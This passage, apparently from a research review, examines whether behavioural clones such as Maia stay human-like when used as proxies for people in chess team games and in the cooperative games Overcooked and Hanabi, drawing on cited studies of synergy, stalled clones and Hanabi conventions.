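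They also had it play whole games. Besides standard chess, it played Chess960, the shuffled-start game also known as Fischer random, and Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. In each variant it played 500 games against five weakened versions of Stockfish, or of a related engine that can play Horde. Separately, it played people and bots on Lichess:

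| Game | Legal moves | Place among six programs | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | 6th | 1178 |

In Horde, the model won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. As Black it captured pieces readily, although it had never trained on a game where the objective was to capture all the opponent's pieces.

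In Chess960, the network slipped two places against Stockfish, but its Lichess rating, which comes from a separate pool, was about the same as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960 too, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. If so, the network and its human opponents both played worse in Chess960.

None of the measures in this study compares the network's moves with people's, so they could show only a similarity in strength. A more relevant test would be to run Maia on the Chess960 games that people play on Lichess and count how many of their moves it predicts. The researchers would need to allow for differences between Chess960 players and the players in Maia's training games.

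### From a test score to a team game

A high held-out score is good evidence that a clone's top-ranked move is a common human choice in ordinary positions, but weak evidence about rare ones, as the density-ratio example showed. Suppose Maia-3 got every move wrong in one kind of position. Its overall accuracy would fall by more than the 0.1-point margin of error only if that kind made up at least 0.18% of the Allie set, or about 1,500 positions. If its accuracy there fell only from 57% to 40%, the set would need about 5,200 such positions for the overall drop to exceed that margin.

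Researchers could score rare positions separately. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for special moves. Allie matched 70% (plus or minus about 4 points) of people's en passant captures, an uncommon type of pawn capture. That is well above its average match rate, so rarity alone doesn't make people unpredictable to a model that imitates them. However, the figure covers only positions in which the person captured en passant, so it leaves out those in which Allie wrongly predicted that they would.

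Rare positions from human games would still be an imperfect sample of those in team games. In a human game, the player to move usually reached the position through their own plans or mistakes. A person partnered with Leela might face the same board without knowing why the last few moves were good.

Models with similar prediction scores can also differ greatly in playing strength. Zhang and colleagues had Allie play people online, setting its rating to match each opponent's. Against 2500-rated players, it performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with search. Yet search raised its prediction accuracy on the full test set by only 0.2 percentage points, though the gain was larger for the strongest players. Against 1100-rated players, both versions performed within about 100 rating points of their opponents, so the problem may be smaller for models that imitate amateurs.

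Many opponents also complained that Allie blundered late in games, where it predicts recorded human moves most accurately. They knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected their judgement. But a player will notice a single absurd move in a game, even if such moves are rare enough to barely change an average over 884,049 positions.

Researchers can't calculate the equivalent score for team positions, because these records contain no moves by 1900-rated human players in positions that Leela and Stockfish helped create.

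## Checks of the model inside chess teams

Shoresh and Loewenstein had no human moves from team positions, so they couldn't measure how often Maia still matched people there. Instead, they checked whether Maia still showed habits that chess writers have observed in people when it shared a side with Leela.

### The Maia–Leela team

The team's manager had a choice to make only when Maia and Leela disagreed, and it chose at random if it had no preference. Neither network searched ahead. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared several managers:

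- The expert manager, a strong version of Stockfish, scored both proposals and took the better one.
- The learned manager saw the board but not the proposals. To train it, the researchers played out the game from both moves whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, and used the results to teach the network which partner to back in which positions.
- The "oracle" simulated the rest of the game after each proposal, with the better of the two networks playing on alone, and took the move that led to the better result. No real team could do this, because it requires a complete model of the opponent.

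Each team played 1,000 test games, one with each colour from 500 opening positions. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. In the main experiment, Leela was about as strong as Maia, and the opponent was a version of Stockfish with its search depth set to one:

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Team with expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
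| Team with expert manager, best result at any depth | 0.501 |
| Team with learned manager | 0.5435 |
| Team with oracle | 0.799 |

A manager that always chose at random scored somewhere between Maia alone and Leela alone.

Shoresh and Loewenstein say that a team has synergy if it outscores its best member. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, set the same standard for teams of a person and a machine:

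Synergy = team's score − the higher of the person's score alone and the machine's score alone

Synergy is distinct from augmentation, which only requires the team to outscore the person. With the learned manager, synergy was 0.5435 − 0.3995 = 0.144. This result is sound for a team of two programs, but applying it to people relies on Maia for both the person's score alone and the person's moves within the team. If a real 1900-rated player scored 0.50 alone against the same opponent, and the team's score stayed the same, the synergy would shrink to about 0.04. The team's score would probably change too, but nobody has measured in which direction.

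Maia also replaces only part of the human role in the original freestyle tournaments, where players both proposed moves and made the final decision. Here, a separate manager makes that decision.

The oracle's score also depends on Maia because the oracle used Maia's moves to complete each simulated game in the main experiment, where Maia was the better network. If Maia and Stockfish always reply the same way in the same position, the team can follow a winning line to the end once the oracle has found it. A person would sometimes leave the simulated line, so the same oracle would probably do worse with a human partner, even one whose most likely move was always Maia's.

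Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and strengthened Leela and Stockfish in three steps, keeping those two roughly equal. The expert and learned managers still produced synergy at the first step but not at the next two, where the oracle still produced plenty. The oracle rarely chose Maia's move, which suggested to Shoresh and Loewenstein that the weaker partner makes a few very valuable contributions. Maia's resemblance to people matters most in those few decisions, which would barely affect an average over all positions.

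### Where the team's positions come from

The partner, the opponent and the experimenters all influence which positions Maia is given. Engine developers often start test games from varied openings to cover more of chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein did the same, using over 28,000 opening positions for training and the separate 500 for testing. Players rated 1900 may rarely choose some of these openings.

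Stockfish then makes half of all the moves. Although Leela is an equal member of the team, it changes the game only when its proposal differs from Maia's and the manager picks it. If the two networks agree on half of their turns and the manager chooses at random, Maia's proposal is played on three-quarters of the team's turns. On average, out of every eight moves in the game, Stockfish makes four, three match Maia's proposal, and Leela changes only one. Stockfish, as the opponent, could therefore do more than Leela, Maia's partner, to take play away from human games.

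The team also plays every game to its end, while people often resign when far behind, so records of human games may contain relatively few examples of some very one-sided positions.

The learned manager adds a further kind of selection, because it decides in which positions Maia's proposal counts. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions where it preferred each network:

| Average in those positions | Manager preferred Maia | Manager preferred Leela |
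|---|---|---|
| Half-moves played so far | 50.1 | 39.1 |
| Team's material, in points | 28.2 | 28.7 |
| Opponent's material, in points | 22.7 | 27.7 |

When the manager preferred Maia, the team was ahead by an average of 5.5 points, slightly more than the value of a rook. When it preferred Leela, the average lead was 1 point. The two groups of positions still overlap heavily. No tested feature scored above 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference between the groups and 1 means the largest possible difference. Even so, checks of whether Maia stays human-like in this team should give extra weight to positions where the team is well ahead.

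### The search for human habits

Shoresh and Loewenstein took their list of habits from *Invisible Chess Moves*, a 2012 book by Yochanan Afek and Emmanuel Neiman about good moves that people tend to miss. According to the book, people notice forward moves more easily than retreats, and central moves more easily than moves at the sides. They also follow rules taught in chess clubs, such as castling and bringing out their pieces, and are drawn to forceful moves, such as captures and checks.

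For the check, the team played Stockfish with a manager that chose at random. The researchers collected 10,000 pairs of proposals from positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, and counted how often each network's proposals had each feature:

| Human habit | Maia's proposals compared with Leela's | Fits the habit? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring captures and checks | More of both | Yes |
| Castling | More often | Yes |
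| Developing pieces | More moves by knights, bishops and queens | Yes |
| Avoiding backward moves | No sign of avoidance | No |
| Overlooking moves at the sides | Fewer moves within the three files nearest either edge | Yes |

Maia therefore showed most of the habits. The evidence for what the researchers call geometric bias was mixed, since Maia made fewer moves at the sides of the board but didn't avoid retreats.

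### Why the habits are weak evidence

These results show how Maia differs from Leela, but not that it resembles people. Suppose 1900-rated players would capture in 30% of these positions, Leela in 20% and Maia in 45%. Maia would pass the check because it captures more often than Leela, but its rate would be 15 points from the human rate, while Leela's would be only 10 points away.

Leela may also be the unusual one of the pair. It has a reputation for an "alien" style, so another program that had never seen a human game might also capture and castle more than Leela does. A third engine would have helped to rule this out. Shoresh and Loewenstein used Stockfish's proposals as a control when they checked whether the learned manager was predicting its partners' moves, but they had no such control for this comparison.

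They wanted to know whether team play makes Maia less human-like, and answering that requires a comparison between Maia in team positions and Maia in ordinary ones. Imagine that Maia's capture rate exceeds Leela's by 12 points in positions from human games and by 6 points in team games. The check would still find a preference for captures, although half of the original difference had disappeared. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error of each rate is at most half a percentage point if the pairs are independent, so even a much reduced habit could show up clearly. (Pairs from the same game are probably not fully independent, which would make the true error somewhat larger.)

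Using only disagreements also makes the differences look larger. When both networks propose the same move, it has the same features for both, so the difference is zero. If they agree in a share A of all positions, then:

Difference over all positions = (1 − A) × difference where they disagree

When Maia and Leela agree in half of the positions, a 10-point difference in the sample is a 5-point difference overall. The check also leaves out every position where the two agreed, and a person might have played a different move in many of them.

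A more basic limitation is that a model can keep a human habit overall while its predictions of human moves get worse. Suppose people capture 60% of the time in one kind of position and 20% of the time in another, and the two kinds are equally common. A model that reverses these rates still captures 40% of the time overall, as people do, but it puts at least 40% of its probability on the wrong moves in every position. The overall capture rate doesn't reveal this error because it ignores which positions the captures occur in.

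The result is also limited to games with the random manager, and each manager leads the team into a different set of positions. Maia's habits might be much the same with the learned manager and the oracle, which got the best scores, but the check didn't cover those games.

Even so, the results are some evidence that Maia's human-like play doesn't break down completely in team positions. Maia would be unlikely to castle, capture and give check more often than Leela if it were choosing almost at random, and these differences would have shrunk towards zero if it had come to play just like Leela. The results support the narrower claim that several recognisable tendencies persist in positions where the partners disagree. They don't measure how often Maia matches human moves in those positions, so they don't show whether its accuracy there is close to the 50% or more it achieves in human games.

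Shoresh and Loewenstein say Maia's human likeness is not essential to their conclusions. That is fair for their finding that a network can learn when to trust each of two differently trained programs. But their conclusions about human–machine teams do depend on Maia's human likeness, and they acknowledge that they didn't evaluate teams with real people.

### Tag teams and restricted choices

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade and colleagues (2024) used Maia as the weaker partner to study how a strong engine should play when it has to share control. Their two team formats affect Maia in different ways.

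In stochastic tag team, a coin toss before each of the team's turns decides whether the strong engine or Maia moves. The partners can't consult each other, so the engine has to allow for Maia making the team's next move, and even a very strong plan is of little use if Maia won't continue it.

In hand-and-brain chess, one partner, the "brain", names a type of piece, such as a bishop, and the other, the "hand", chooses a legal move with a piece of that type. When the engine is the brain and Maia is the hand, Maia must choose from a narrower set of moves than it learned to choose from.

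This restriction can turn a small error into a large one. Consider a position where people rarely move a bishop, and suppose that both people and Maia respond to the restriction just by ruling out all other pieces. Their probabilities for the remaining moves then grow in proportion until they add up to 100%:

| Move | People, free choice | Maia, free choice | People, bishop named | Maia, bishop named |
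|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bishop move | 3% | 1% | 75% | 25% |
| Second bishop move | 1% | 3% | 25% | 75% |
| All other moves | 96% | 96% | – | – |

If Maia matches people on all the other moves, only 2% of its probability is misplaced when any piece can be moved. A test on ordinary games would hardly detect this error, because people seldom make either bishop move. Once the brain names the bishop, however, 50% of the probability is misplaced. A strong engine acting as the brain may name a piece that people seldom move because it has found something most people would miss.

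Human players may also treat the brain's choice as a hint. A player who hears "bishop" from a strong partner may look harder for a good bishop move and find one they would otherwise have overlooked. Maia learned from games without such hints, so restricting it to moves of the named piece doesn't reproduce this effect. Hand-and-brain can therefore present Maia with an unfamiliar decision in an ordinary position, even if neither the partner nor the opponent has made a strange move.

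### How the partner changes Maia's errors

Hamade and colleagues built several engines to work well with a weaker partner. The engines did better in team games than a conventional AlphaZero-type engine like Leela, though they were weaker in ordinary chess. One of them, the expector, uses its model of Maia to predict what will happen next and picks the move with the best expected result.

In the expector games, Maia's average loss, which measures how much its moves worsen its side's position, was 3.37 with the expector as its partner and 4.21 with the conventional engine. The same network's loss was 20% lower with the expector, so a clone's average loss in a team depends partly on its partner.

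The figure may be lower because the expector leads the game into positions that are easier for any player of Maia's level, in which case people would benefit too. It may instead lead the game into positions where Maia does better than people would. Average loss can't distinguish these explanations because it measures the quality of Maia's moves, not how human-like they are.

The second possibility is a particular concern when an engine uses the clone to plan. Suppose the engine can steer play into any of ten positions, and a real player would find the right reply 70% of the time in each. Maia's predicted rates average 70% but range from 55% to 85%. An engine that relies on these predictions will choose the position rated 85%, where a person will still succeed only 70% of the time. Although Maia's errors cancel out across the ten positions, the engine has selected the one where Maia's prediction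 is most inflated. A conventional engine also creates unusual positions, but it doesn't search for ones where Maia's predicted rate is high.

Hamade and colleagues also tested whether their engines had adapted to weak partners in general or only to Maia. They replaced Maia with a version of Stockfish weakened to the same strength, and the engines tuned to Maia failed with it. Equally strong partners can evidently need different kinds of help, perhaps because they make mistakes in different positions.

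The style of a human proxy can therefore change the result of an experiment even if its strength is right. An engine tuned to Maia may still work with people even though it fails with a weakened Stockfish. The weakened Stockfish matches human moves less well than Maia does, so replacing Maia with it is probably a bigger change than replacing Maia with a person. How much of the benefit would carry over to people depends on how closely they resemble Maia in the positions the tuned engine prefers.

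### Teams with real players

Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 chess studies published from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that evaluated human–AI synergy, none of which involved a language model. They sorted the studies by topic and didn't record whether a human-imitating model matched people's moves in positions from team games.

For *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 members of a local chess club, rated 400 to 2200, play hand-and-brain with a version of Maia set to 1500. Before every turn, the participant chose whether to be the hand or the brain. The opponents were Chess.com bots rated as close as possible to the participant. Participants knew that their partner was an AI, but not which one or how strong it was.

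The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. Neither the participants nor Maia played the same bots alone, so these results can't show synergy, or even whether Maia helped.

On scales from 0 to 6, participants gave Maia an average of 3.0 for trust, 2.72 for satisfaction and 2.4 for team cohesion. Nargund and colleagues interpret the trust score as a lack of trust, though 3.0 is the middle of the scale. Participants who won gave higher scores on all three measures, but only the difference in cohesion was statistically significant.

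In interviews, one participant called Maia's play "either reasonable or really, really stupid". Another thought it was getting worse on purpose. Others had a better experience, and one found that Maia's decisions fitted their own intentions closely enough to make the game feel "streamlined". *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Yang's account of an earlier stage with eight players, mentions frustration when Maia disrupted players' plans or shuffled pieces without a clear purpose. Yang explains that the team had chosen Maia because its human-like errors should make it easier to understand as a partner.

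These complaints may have causes other than Maia becoming less human-like in team games. A 1500-rated person also makes moves that look foolish to a player rated 2200. When the participant was the brain, Maia had to move the type of piece they named, even if it would otherwise have moved another, and this restriction may have caused some of the worst moves. Participants also had no human partner of the same strength for comparison, so it is unclear whether such a partner would have frustrated them less.

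The interviews support the idea that people treat the named piece as a hint. One participant, playing as the hand, wondered "why does it want me to move that piece?" and considered that there might be deeper reasoning behind it. Another said Maia's choice of piece led to second-guessing. A model that only rules out the other pieces has no equivalent of either reaction.

Participants made 609 moves as the hand and chose the type of piece 558 times as the brain. These are human decisions in positions that a person and Maia had reached together, the kind of evidence Shoresh and Loewenstein lacked. Nargund and colleagues used them to study when people switch roles, but didn't compare them with Maia's predictions. Such a comparison would need to allow for the players' wide range of ratings and their freedom to choose their role. It also wouldn't cover teams with a superhuman partner, since Maia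 was the only AI on the team.

### Simulated and real encounters

*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026), a study of opponents, comes closer to the missing comparison with people. Hanna built models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, without using any games the eight had played against each other. Hanna then had the models play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same players, covering all 28 pairings.

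The comparison used the same formula as the misplaced probability described earlier, half the sum of the absolute differences, but applied it to whole games. One measure compared wins, draws and losses, and the other compared families of openings. Hanna tried two main ways of adapting a general model to each player. The first mostly improved the match in results. The second greatly improved the match in openings but had little effect on results.

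With the second method, Hanna also tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players, and the correct assignment gave the closest match in openings. The models had therefore learned something about each player that carried over to opponents missing from their training games. The match was only partial, but some pairs had as few as 25 real games, so even perfect models would have shown some difference by chance.

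The change of opponent was also fairly mild, since one elite player replaced another and no engine shared control of a side. Hanna did, however, use Stockfish to make poor moves less likely. Among the model's five most probable moves, this correction divided the relative probability of a move one pawn worse than the best by about 7.4. It could therefore hide a model's tendency to blunder in unfamiliar positions.

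Comparing openings and results also leaves most of the game unexamined, because two sets of games can have the same openings and the same share of draws but different moves in between. The models couldn't resign or agree to a draw, so they sometimes had to play on in positions where the real players would have stopped.

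## Experiments with clones in cooperative games

When a clone stops resembling people, the change is easier to see in cooperative games than in chess. A chess clone still plays a legal game with a believable result, but in a cooperative game both players share one score, and a clone that stops cooperating ruins it.

Researchers have used two cooperative games. In Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game, two players each control a cook in a small kitchen. To earn 20 points, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. At every timestep, each player can move the cook in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever the cook is facing.

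Hanabi is a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earn a point for every card played correctly. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. In the research version, a third failed play ends the game with a score of zero.

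### Clones that stood still

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the Overcooked test and the clones that many later studies copied. For each of five kitchens, they kept 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people. They trained one clone on half of these games and a second on the other half, so that they could train an agent with the first clone and test it with the second. Each clone learned from roughly 15,000 decisions, a tiny fraction of what each original Maia network had. To compensate for the small amount of data, the researchers described each situation with 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion.

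The clones sometimes kept repeating the same action, for example when two of them kept walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random once it had spent three timesteps in the same place. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect. In a separate experiment, they removed the randomness from every agent's choices so that a planning program could predict its partner. The agents then often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game.

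Distribution shift is one possible cause, but a clone can also get stuck in a situation that is common in human games. These clones had no record of how long a situation had lasted. Imagine that people who are waiting for a partner to clear a corridor always stand still for nine timesteps and move on the tenth. The recordings then contain nine examples of "do nothing" for every example of "move", all with the same features. The best possible clone without memory gives "do nothing" a probability of 90%, with these results:

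| | Still waiting after 10 timesteps | Still waiting after 30 timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 0% |
| Clone that samples from its probabilities | 35% | 4% |
| Clone that always takes its top action | 100% | 100% |

The clone that always takes its most probable action predicts 90% of people's actions in the corridor, but it never leaves. Two such clones waiting for each other would score no points for the rest of the game. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the clone's probabilities are already as accurate as they can be without memory.

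Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) report in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* that 58% of the actions in the recordings of people playing were "do nothing". They suspect that the game ran too fast for people to react. A model that always predicted "do nothing" would never serve a soup, but its predictions would be right 58% of the time.

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), a network trained on the play of thousands of random policies seemed to predict people's actions about as well as cloning did, but largely because it kept predicting that they would stay still. Cloning still did comparatively well when the researchers excluded those actions, so the clones had learned more than when people stay still.

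### How later studies handled the fault

Later researchers mostly kept the clones and patched them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) followed the same cloning procedure for four new kitchens, with 28 to 31 games for each. Mahlau and colleagues kept the random-action rule and, like an earlier team led by Lou, removed "do nothing" from the clone's options. The 2019 recordings are still in use. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested their agents with clones trained on those recordings and with real people.

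Removing "do nothing" stops the clone from idling but makes it less human-like. If people stand still in 58% of cases and the clone never does, at least 58% of its probability is misplaced on average, even in the situations people recorded. The milder rule has a similar but smaller effect, because it also interrupts waits that a person would have continued. If people mostly stood still because the game was too fast, a clone that moves more may be closer to how they would play with more time, but that would be a guess, with no recordings to check it against.

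A patched clone can still meet situations that its recordings don't cover. Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022) warn in *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* that clones "work poorly if out of distribution" and that other players can quickly push a game into such situations. They give this as a drawback of testing with clones but don't measure the effect.

Agents that never imitated anyone can get stuck too. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports on the 2019 project's agents that had learned by trial and error, some with a clone as their partner. When a human partner did something unexpected, such as leaving plates on several counters, these agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. They were capable of every step needed to make more soup. The unfamiliar situation itself seems to have caused the trouble.

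Memory would let a clone learn how long people wait, but it can also lead the clone to repeat its own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) found this tendency in clones that controlled simulated bodies and had access to past observations. The self-driving car that brakes because it has just braked has the same fault. On one simulated walker, a method that discouraged the copying roughly doubled the average reward, from 592 to 1,296.

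A clone may get stuck because it can't track elapsed time, because it copies its own last action, or because it has reached a situation unlike any in its training data. Only the last is drift in unfamiliar positions. The Overcooked clones didn't receive their past actions as input, so they couldn't have been copying them. The 2019 experiments don't distinguish between the other two explanations.

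### Hanabi clones that predict well and score zero

The Overcooked clones might have failed because they had only fifteen thousand decisions to learn from. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained Hanabi clones on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, where players share a published set of conventions. The clones could use the whole history of a game, including the partner's actions. After each pass through the data, the researchers had the clone play with copies of itself and kept the version that scored best.

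Even these versions often scored zero in games with copies of themselves. The two-player clones did so in 11.4% and 17.7% of games, and the three-player clones in 75.8% and 66.0%. Yet the two-player clones matched about 66% and 71% of people's actions in games held out of training. The more accurate of these two scored zero more often, although two clones are too few to establish a pattern.

People also lose at Hanabi. None of the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released scored below 13, but those games appear to have been selected by score. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used a less selective set of 425 games from the same site, 87 of which scored below 13. Some of the two-player collapses may therefore be no worse than what people do. It is much harder to explain the three-player results this way, because two-thirds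 or more of those games scored zero.

A clone can predict people's moves well and still collapse often when it plays, partly because its mistakes can build up only when its own earlier moves affect the positions it faces. In the prediction test, people made every earlier move.

Accuracy and game scores also weigh mistakes differently. Accuracy counts every action equally, and many mismatches are harmless, such as giving one useful hint instead of another. Hanabi punishes failed plays very heavily, because the third one ends the game. Suppose a team makes a failed play on 2% of its turns, independently of earlier turns. Over the roughly 65 turns of a two-player game, the chance of at least three failures is about 14%. At a 6% rate, over the 58 turns of a typical three-player game, it is about 68%. These probabilities are close to the observed collapse rates, although failures on 2% of turns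 would barely lower an accuracy score.

This calculation assumes no drift. In real play, failures probably cluster, because a misread hint leaves both players with wrong beliefs about the cards, and successful human games contain few examples of how to recover. Dizdarević and colleagues found that teams containing clones either coordinated very well or failed completely, and took this as a sign that clones are brittle in unfamiliar situations. But the three-failure rule alone would produce much the same split, since a team keeps nearly all its points after two failures and loses them all after the third.

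Their public benchmark contains an even sharper contrast. There, agents play with stand-ins for people that began as clones and then went through further training. The benchmark also scores how well each agent predicts human actions:

| Two-player agent | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clone of the released games | 0.86 | 2.12 |
| Off-belief learning, which uses no human data | 1.33 | 21.04 |
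| Agent trained to partner a clone | 10.82 | 19.41 |

Of all the agents limited to the released games, the plain clone predicted people best but scored worst, with more than half of its games ending in a score of zero. The agent trained to partner a clone predicted human actions very poorly, yet it scored more than nine times as much. A researcher who chose between these agents by prediction loss alone would pick the plain clone, even though it scored worst.

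### Measuring conventions

A zero score shows that cooperation broke down, but not which human habits the clone had lost. Fukushima and Puphal looked for these habits in how players read hints. Their measure, the convention gap, compares how often plays fail with how often they should fail if hints meant only what they literally state:

Convention gap = average literal probability of failure − actual failure rate

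The literal probability is the exact chance that the chosen card can't go on a stack. A program calculates it from the hints the player has received and all the cards the player can see, ignoring why the partner chose each hint. If five plays have literal failure probabilities of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, the average is 40%. If one of them fails, the actual failure rate is 20%, so the gap is +20 percentage points.

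In strong artificial players, most of the gap between a play's literal failure probability and its actual failure rate comes from a common convention. A hint that a card is red reveals nothing about its rank, so playing the card immediately looks reckless. But if both players treat a colour hint as an instruction to play the card, doing so is nearly always safe. For one such agent, these plays had a literal failure probability of 41.1% but failed only 0.8% of the time, a gap of +40.3 points.

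That agent comes from off-belief learning, a method that produces a series of agents. Level 1 learns to take past actions only at face value. Each later level learns to interpret them as if the previous level had taken them, so it can pick up more conventions. The overall gap rises from +1.57 points at level 1 to +21.68 at level 5, compared with +26.16 for people in the 425 games.

A larger gap doesn't mean better play, since the people had a larger gap than Level 5 but averaged 18.52 points a game to its 24.16. A positive gap doesn't prove an agreed convention either, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also makes plays succeed more often than the literal odds.

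People differed most from the agents in what Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference, where a player hints at one card to get their partner to play a different one. The site's players teach a version called the finesse. In 193 plays of an unhinted card right after a colour hint to another card, the literal failure probability averaged 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. The same pattern appeared in a separate set of games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, so it wasn't limited to one sample.

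### A clone of people and a clone of an agent

Fukushima and Puphal then trained a clone on 1,700 of the released human games and kept the other 158 for checking. As a control they trained a second clone on games that level 5 had played with itself. Both clones had the same network design, training settings and amount of data. Before any training, the researchers registered four predictions:

- The clone of level 5 would keep its source's pattern of gaps, including the large one after a fresh colour hint.
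- The human clone would keep the colour-hint convention but lose indirect reference and the human gaps on unhinted cards.
- Clones would preserve more of their source's pattern as the training data grew.
- The human clone would coordinate less well with copies of itself than the clone of level 5.

The fourth prediction barely held. The human clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, and the clone of level 5 did so in 97.2% of its games. Both played so badly that the difference is weak evidence. Their games were also unusable for measuring gaps, so the researchers paired each clone with the original level 5 for 500 games and counted only the clone's own plays.

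With this partner, the human clone kept the common convention and lost the rarer ones:

| Play | People with people | Level 5 with itself | Human clone with level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, right after a colour hint on it | +51 to +52 | +56.8 | +59.9 |
| Any card, right after a colour hint on another card | +61.3 | +13.7 | −5.7 |
| Any card, right after a rank hint on another card | +41.1 | +10.3 | −8.1 |
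| Newest card, never hinted | +48.8 | +23.5 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | +43.2 | +18.3 | −17.6 |

The clone's −5.7 for indirect reference is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −21.6 to +12.9. That interval includes zero but is far below the human figure. For unhinted newest cards, the interval is −37.6 to −24.4, so the clone clearly did worse than the literal odds. It failed in 95.5% of these plays, whereas the hints and visible cards implied a failure rate of about 63.5%. The clone had learned that people sometimes play a card nobody has hinted at, but it had not learned when they do so.

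The losses in the last four rows overlap. Of the 484 unhinted cards that people played, 286 came straight after a hint to another card, which means many plays count in two rows. A clone that no longer used the finesse would do badly in both.

The clone's +59.9 in the first row also differs from the human figure. It is about 8 points higher and closer to the figure for its partner, level 5. Level 5 hints at colours in a way that makes immediate plays very safe, which may have raised the clone's figure above what it would be with a human partner.

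### A failure to copy, or a different partner?

The table compares people who had human partners with a clone that had an artificial partner. This difference matters most for the finesse, in which a player hints about one card to get another played. A finesse works only if the partner giving the hint intends it. Human players on the site use finesses, but level 5 hardly ever does, so the same hint from level 5 usually isn't one. Even a perfect copy of a human player would fail if it treated level 5's hints as finesses.

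Changing only an agent's partner can have a large effect. When Fukushima and Puphal paired agents from different levels, level 5's gap after fresh colour hints fell from about +40 points with a copy of itself to about +14 with level 1. Its failure rate on those plays rose from about 1% to 13.3%. Level 5 itself hadn't changed, and it kept acting on a convention that level 1 didn't share.

The clone of level 5 is a partial control because it played with the same partner as the human clone. Its gaps across situations correlated at 0.929 with those of level 5 itself. On unhinted newest cards, its gap was +2.6 points, compared with −32.0 for the human clone. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the partner alone can't explain the human clone's result.

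This control makes it unlikely that the network design or the amount of data is the whole explanation. However, the control clone had learned from games with Level 5 as the partner, while Level 5 was a new partner for the human clone. The difference between the clones could still come partly from that change of partner.

The control clone is better evidence that copying itself fails, because it played with a familiar partner and still lost most of level 5's gap. On unhinted newest cards, the gap was +23.5 points for level 5 and only +2.6 for its clone (interval −11.2 to +16.7). The clone's own mistakes could still have led it into games unlike those it had learned from, but an unfamiliar partner was not the cause.

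Anyone using a clone as a human proxy needs to know which cause explains its failures. If a person would also have misread level 5's hints, the clone was correctly imitating how people play in an unfamiliar team. If a person would have noticed after one failed play that this partner doesn't use finesses, the clone was a poor substitute. It isn't possible to tell which is true from the human figures in the table, because none of those people played with level 5.

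Testing whether the clone predicts the finesse where people played it in the 158 held-out human games would remove the partner's influence from the comparison. The answer would be rough at best, because players make about 24 plays in a game and about 1% of plays follow a colour hint to another card, which leaves only about 40 examples.

Ordinary team chess is less prone to this problem than Hanabi. Leela's moves are visible on the board, and the value of a strong move doesn't depend on a shared convention. Hand-and-brain chess is closer to Hanabi because the named piece can act as a hint. Even a clone trained on hand-and-brain games between people could misinterpret an engine's hints.

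### Rare situations and the amount of data

According to Fukushima and Puphal, the human clone's losses depended on how often a situation appeared in training, not on how large its gap was. Plays right after a colour hint on the same card made up 31.5% of all plays in the released games, while each situation that the clone lost made up 0.7% to 1.1%. At 24 plays a game, 1,700 games contain about 13,000 examples of the common situation and about 300 to 450 of each rare one.

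The Hanabi clone learned from 1,700 games, and each original Maia network had about as many examples of a one-in-a-million kind of position. The Hanabi result suggests that this may be too few. The comparison is loose, though, because Maia could also learn what matters on a chessboard from hundreds of millions of related positions, while the Hanabi clone had to learn the whole game from those 1,700 games.

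The losses may also have causes other than rarity. A finesse is harder to learn than a colour hint, because the card to play isn't the card the hint touches. An equally rare but simpler convention might have survived. The control clone's loss on unhinted cards supports rarity as an explanation, since level 5 makes such plays only 0.8% of the time. But with so few situations to compare, the effects of frequency and difficulty are hard to separate.

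Clones of level 5 matched it more closely when they were trained on more games. With 1,858, 5,000 and 20,000 games, their gap patterns correlated with level 5's at 0.842, 0.916 and 0.967. The clone trained on 20,000 games had an overall gap of +21.22 points, almost the same as level 5's +21.68. Fukushima and Puphal ran this series only for clones of level 5, which almost never uses indirect reference. The results therefore show that the method can copy a player closely, but not how many human games a clone would need to learn the finesse.

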